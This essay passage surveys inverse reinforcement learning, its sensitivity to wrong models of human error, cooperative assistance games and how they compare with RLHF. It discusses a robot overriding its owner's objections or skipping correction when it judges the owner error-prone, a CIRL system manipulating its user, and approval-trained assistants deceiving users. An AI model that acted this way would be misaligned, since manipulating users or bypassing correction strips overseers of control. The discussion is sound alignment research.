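Researchers can reduce the mathematical ambiguity of rewards by watching experts in varied environments, but new environments don't help with this problem, because the planner can account for whatever the person does in them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. For example, we might assume that the man's calm judgment on Sunday counts for more than the choice he made on Thursday when he was tired. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they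 often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions, plus enough data, would determine the rest.

### How wrong can the model of mistakes be?

Maximum-entropy IRL already assumes that mistakes are random and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. If the man watches television on eight evenings out of ten, it infers that he values television 1.39 units more than the call. But if the effort of picking up the phone puts him off by 2 units more than he would endorse, he actually values the call 0.61 units more than television. Observing him for another year would make the 1.39 estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of it is bias.

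Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues that found this kind of failure. When people repeat the same mistake, an algorithm that assumes errors are random infers that they prefer it. Evans and colleagues added specific biases to the model, such as placing too much weight on the near future, and inferred the biases and preferences together. Their method can distinguish procrastination from indifference only because they included procrastination in the model.

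Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much error each standard model of behavior can tolerate. Their weaker test requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger test requires it to rank every policy the same way.

| Model of the person | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
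|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | Tolerates no error in the model | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational (each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ)) | Holds if the person takes the best action most often in every situation | Tolerates only a wrong guess at how random the person is |
| Maximum causal entropy | Tolerates some errors that are hard to describe intuitively | Tolerates only a wrong guess at how random the person is |

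The middle row is fairly good news for IRL. The algorithm will still find the best policy under almost any pattern of human error, as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. The man on the sofa fails this condition if he values the call more, and so does anyone else who regrets what they usually do.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose someone gives up a reward of 5 today for another reward in three years. If they discount by 10 percent a year, the later reward must be worth at least 6.9 to them. An algorithm that assumes 50 percent would infer that it must be worth at least 40, and a machine that relied on that figure could sacrifice far too much to obtain the reward. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often pick the discount factor rather arbitrarily. Wrong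 transition probabilities cause trouble whenever people hold false beliefs. If a driver heads for a bridge without knowing that it is closed, an algorithm that takes the closure into account and assumes the driver does too will infer that the driver wants to reach a dead end.

These tests require an exact match, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies. But their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

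The result shows that large errors are possible, but it doesn't show how often they occur with real people. It also matters less to engineers than to alignment researchers because, as Skalse and Abate point out, someone who uses IRL to imitate a driver doesn't mind a wrong reward if the car drives well. Still, mild versions of the same failure have occurred in practice. For example, when Crusher's drivers took wide detours, the algorithm wrongly inferred that grass had a low cost.

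### A machine that isn't sure what we want

If every model of human error is somewhat wrong, inferring one reward function and then maximizing it is risky. Stuart Russell, who brought IRL into machine learning, wants machines to remain uncertain about the objective and keep learning about it from people.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) formalizes this idea as a game between a human and a robot, known as CIRL. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Researchers also call such games *assistance games*.

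Classic IRL assumes that the expert acts as if nobody were watching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that in CIRL the human has a reason to act informatively, because a better-informed robot is more helpful. Suppose a woman values an apple at 5, a pear at 4 and a plum at 1. She picks three fruits while the robot watches, and tomorrow the robot will buy ten more at a shop that has no apples. If she takes three apples, she gets 15, but the robot has to guess between pears and plums, so the fruit it buys will be worth 25 to her on average. If she takes two apples and a pear, she gets 14, but the robot can tell that it should buy pears, which are worth 40 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting optimally in isolation is not optimal in CIRL.

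Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot is 80 percent sure that its owner wants a tree cut down. Cutting it is worth 10 if the robot is right and −20 if it is wrong, and leaving the tree is worth 0. If the robot just cuts, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it first asks an owner who always answers correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. It gains in the same way from letting the owner switch it off before it cuts a tree the owner wants to keep. A robot that is certain the owner wants the tree cut expects 10 whether or not it asks, so it has no such reason to accept correction.

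The gain from asking depends on how often the robot thinks its owner answers wrongly. If it thinks the error rate is 20 percent, asking is worth 5.6, compared with 4 for cutting down the tree without asking. At 40 percent, asking is worth only 3.2, so the robot cuts down the tree without asking. CIRL therefore still depends on a good model of human error. A robot with a bad model can become confident about the wrong objective, or wrongly decide that its owner's objections are mistakes.

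### Objections to assistance games

Critics first objected to the amount of computation CIRL requires. Solving a CIRL game means planning with hidden information, and the standard methods slow down badly as the number of possible actions grows. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduced the running time exponentially and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. This made larger games solvable, but they were still far smaller than a language model's task.

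Another objection is that people often don't know their own reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns what they like only by trying it. At each step the person suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and the person finds out how good the chosen one was. Suppose someone tries the noodle shop, likes it and suggests it again. If the robot treats the suggestion as a settled preference, it will keep ordering noodles, and the person will never find out that they prefer the curry next door. Chan and colleagues prove that ignoring the person's learning can lead to bad results however long the interaction lasts. With some simple kinds of learner, the robot can avoid this by exploring on the person's behalf at a slowly falling rate.

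The machine might also manipulate the person whose values it is learning. Stuart Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that a CIRL system able to predict and influence people could make its user confirm whichever reward was easiest to maximize. Christiano replied in the comments that if the model treats the person's values as fixed before the machine acts, forcing an answer reveals nothing about those values, so the machine has no reason to do it.

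In an example from a commenter called jessicata, a machine assigns a 40 percent probability to a person liking heroin. Taking the drug is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. They will report their preference correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not they take it. Giving them heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, or −1, and makes their answer no more informative, so the machine doesn't give it to them.

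Armstrong replied that this depends on a reasonable model of human error. If the machine assumes that people are always rational, and someone held at gunpoint says they are happy, the machine will conclude that they like being threatened. Christiano seems right about a machine with a reasonable model, and he acknowledged that such a model is very hard to specify. The disagreement about manipulation therefore depends on how the machine models human mistakes.

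*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that the reward function may not exist. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A robot that is unsure whether a parent values an evening with the children at 3 or at 5 still assumes that a correct number exists. The paper also objects that both IRL and assistance games derive how a machine should behave from facts about how people do behave, although it grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches.

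This is a serious problem for ambitious value learning, but less so for a machine that books appointments, because the machine can let the parent decide about the evening. One reader of Christiano's essay on goal inference similarly suggested that where a preference is undefined, the machine could protect the person's ability to choose.

Some of the early criticism also misjudged what the researchers wanted. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai worried that people working on IRL had overlooked how much moral philosophy a machine would have to do. A commenter with experience of IRL research replied that such algorithms were meant to learn short-term preferences, not all human values. Christiano got the impression from one conversation that Russell expected machines to learn how people want to deliberate about hard questions and then deliberate that way, though Christiano said he might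 have misunderstood. A commenter on *IRL in General Environments* denied that researchers at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI considered IRL nearly complete.

### Looking back

Lawrence Chan reviewed the assistive bandit work seven years later in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks that people often have to discover what they like, and that it is important to model how they fall short of acting on their preferences. But the setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and the work never showed how to use its insight in a practical algorithm. It found good robot policies by running general-purpose reinforcement learning on simulated people.

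Chan is harsher on assistance games as a whole. In Chan's view, they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and they weren't very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, developers had settled on RLHF, which has no human acting alongside the machine and doesn't explicitly model people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it would be impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. If they had been right, learning from behavior that people produce anyway would have been very attractive, but the 2017 experiments showed that a modest number of comparisons could be enough. Christiano adds that much of the earlier alignment work addressed problems that RLHF also solves, and that a lot of it would be necessary only if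 RLHF needed far too much data.

When a reader asked for examples, a commenter named IRL. The commenter said that its main advantage was often that it needed less data from people, but that its inferences about their preferences were predictably worse than RLHF's. The commenter thought IRL research could still have a real chance of overcoming RLHF's limitations, but that most researchers weren't thinking carefully about how.

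Other commenters asked whether copying people would be safer than either. One argued that a model trained only to predict human text stays close to the world that text describes, and that RLHF pulls it away. Another replied that most of these differences already appear after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. In his post, Christiano says imitation is probably not safer at a given level of usefulness, but he is uncertain and thinks experiments would have to settle it.

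Assistance games still have supporters. In 2025, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Anca Dragan, called them a promising alternative to RLHF in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*. They argue that an assistant trained to earn a user's approval has an incentive to deceive the user, whereas one in an assistance game is rewarded only for serving the user's hidden goal. They accept that researchers had explored these games only in simple settings, because the planning is intractable and users are hard to model accurately. Their own assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft, which is a much larger problem than the early games, but the hidden goal is still a building, a very narrow kind of value.

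Other recent work is also mostly narrow. *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Oulasvirta, 2026) uses a related two-agent model to describe how recommendation engines and adaptive software help their users. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists the topic as an AI safety research agenda and names Russell, Dragan and Skalse among those involved.

### Which of IRL's problems would remain?

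Robot developers dropped IRL mostly because it took a lot of computation and easier methods worked. Their choice doesn't show whether machines can learn values from behavior, so it helps to separate IRL's problems by cause.

| Problem | Source | Does RLHF share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an inner loop after every change to the reward | Engineering cost | Partly, since it also trains a policy on a changing reward, but without solving the whole problem each time |
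| Supplying features, a map or a simulator | Engineering cost | Rarely for language models |
| Telling values from mistakes | Any learning from people | Yes |
| Putting everything a person values on one scale | Any single learned reward | Yes |
| A policy that exploits errors in the reward | Any learned reward | Yes |
| Finding people who can do the task well | Demonstrations | No, though they have to be able to judge it |
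| Working out what the person believed and was planning | Demonstrations | Much less |

The engineering costs of IRL are weak evidence about alignment. Newer algorithms have reduced them, and a laboratory that badly wanted to run IRL on a large model could probably pay for it, but it would still not know which row of the television table was true.

Comparisons do not remove that problem either. The Bradley-Terry formula is also a model of human error, and a rater who always picks the worse answer fits the opposite reward perfectly. Developers dismiss this possibility because they instructed raters to pick the better answer and assume that they mostly did. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

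This assumption is also more modest than the one IRL needs. On Sunday, someone could ask the man whether he would rather have called his sister or watched television on Thursday. His answer might still be wrong, or he might say what he thinks the questioner wants to hear. But he is no longer on the sofa, and nobody has to infer from his behavior how much the effort of calling put him off. Similarly, a rater can see that a route ends at a closed bridge, whatever the driver believed on the way there.

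This advantage depends on the rater's ability to judge the result. Christiano, who defends RLHF, lists the difficulty of evaluating consequences among the reasons it may eventually fail. Few people could say which of two city plans would leave residents better off in thirty years. On such questions, a rater's choice may reflect their blind spots as much as their values, and RLHF would need a model of human error almost as much as IRL does.

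Large language models may make such a model easier to build. They have learned from a great deal of text in which people regret their choices, give advice and accuse one another of foolishness, so they can probably explain why someone might watch television and wish he had called instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because writing is also behavior and people often write things they don't mean. Somebody has to decide which statements the machine should rely on, as developers already do when they write instructions for raters or a rubric for a model that grades answers.
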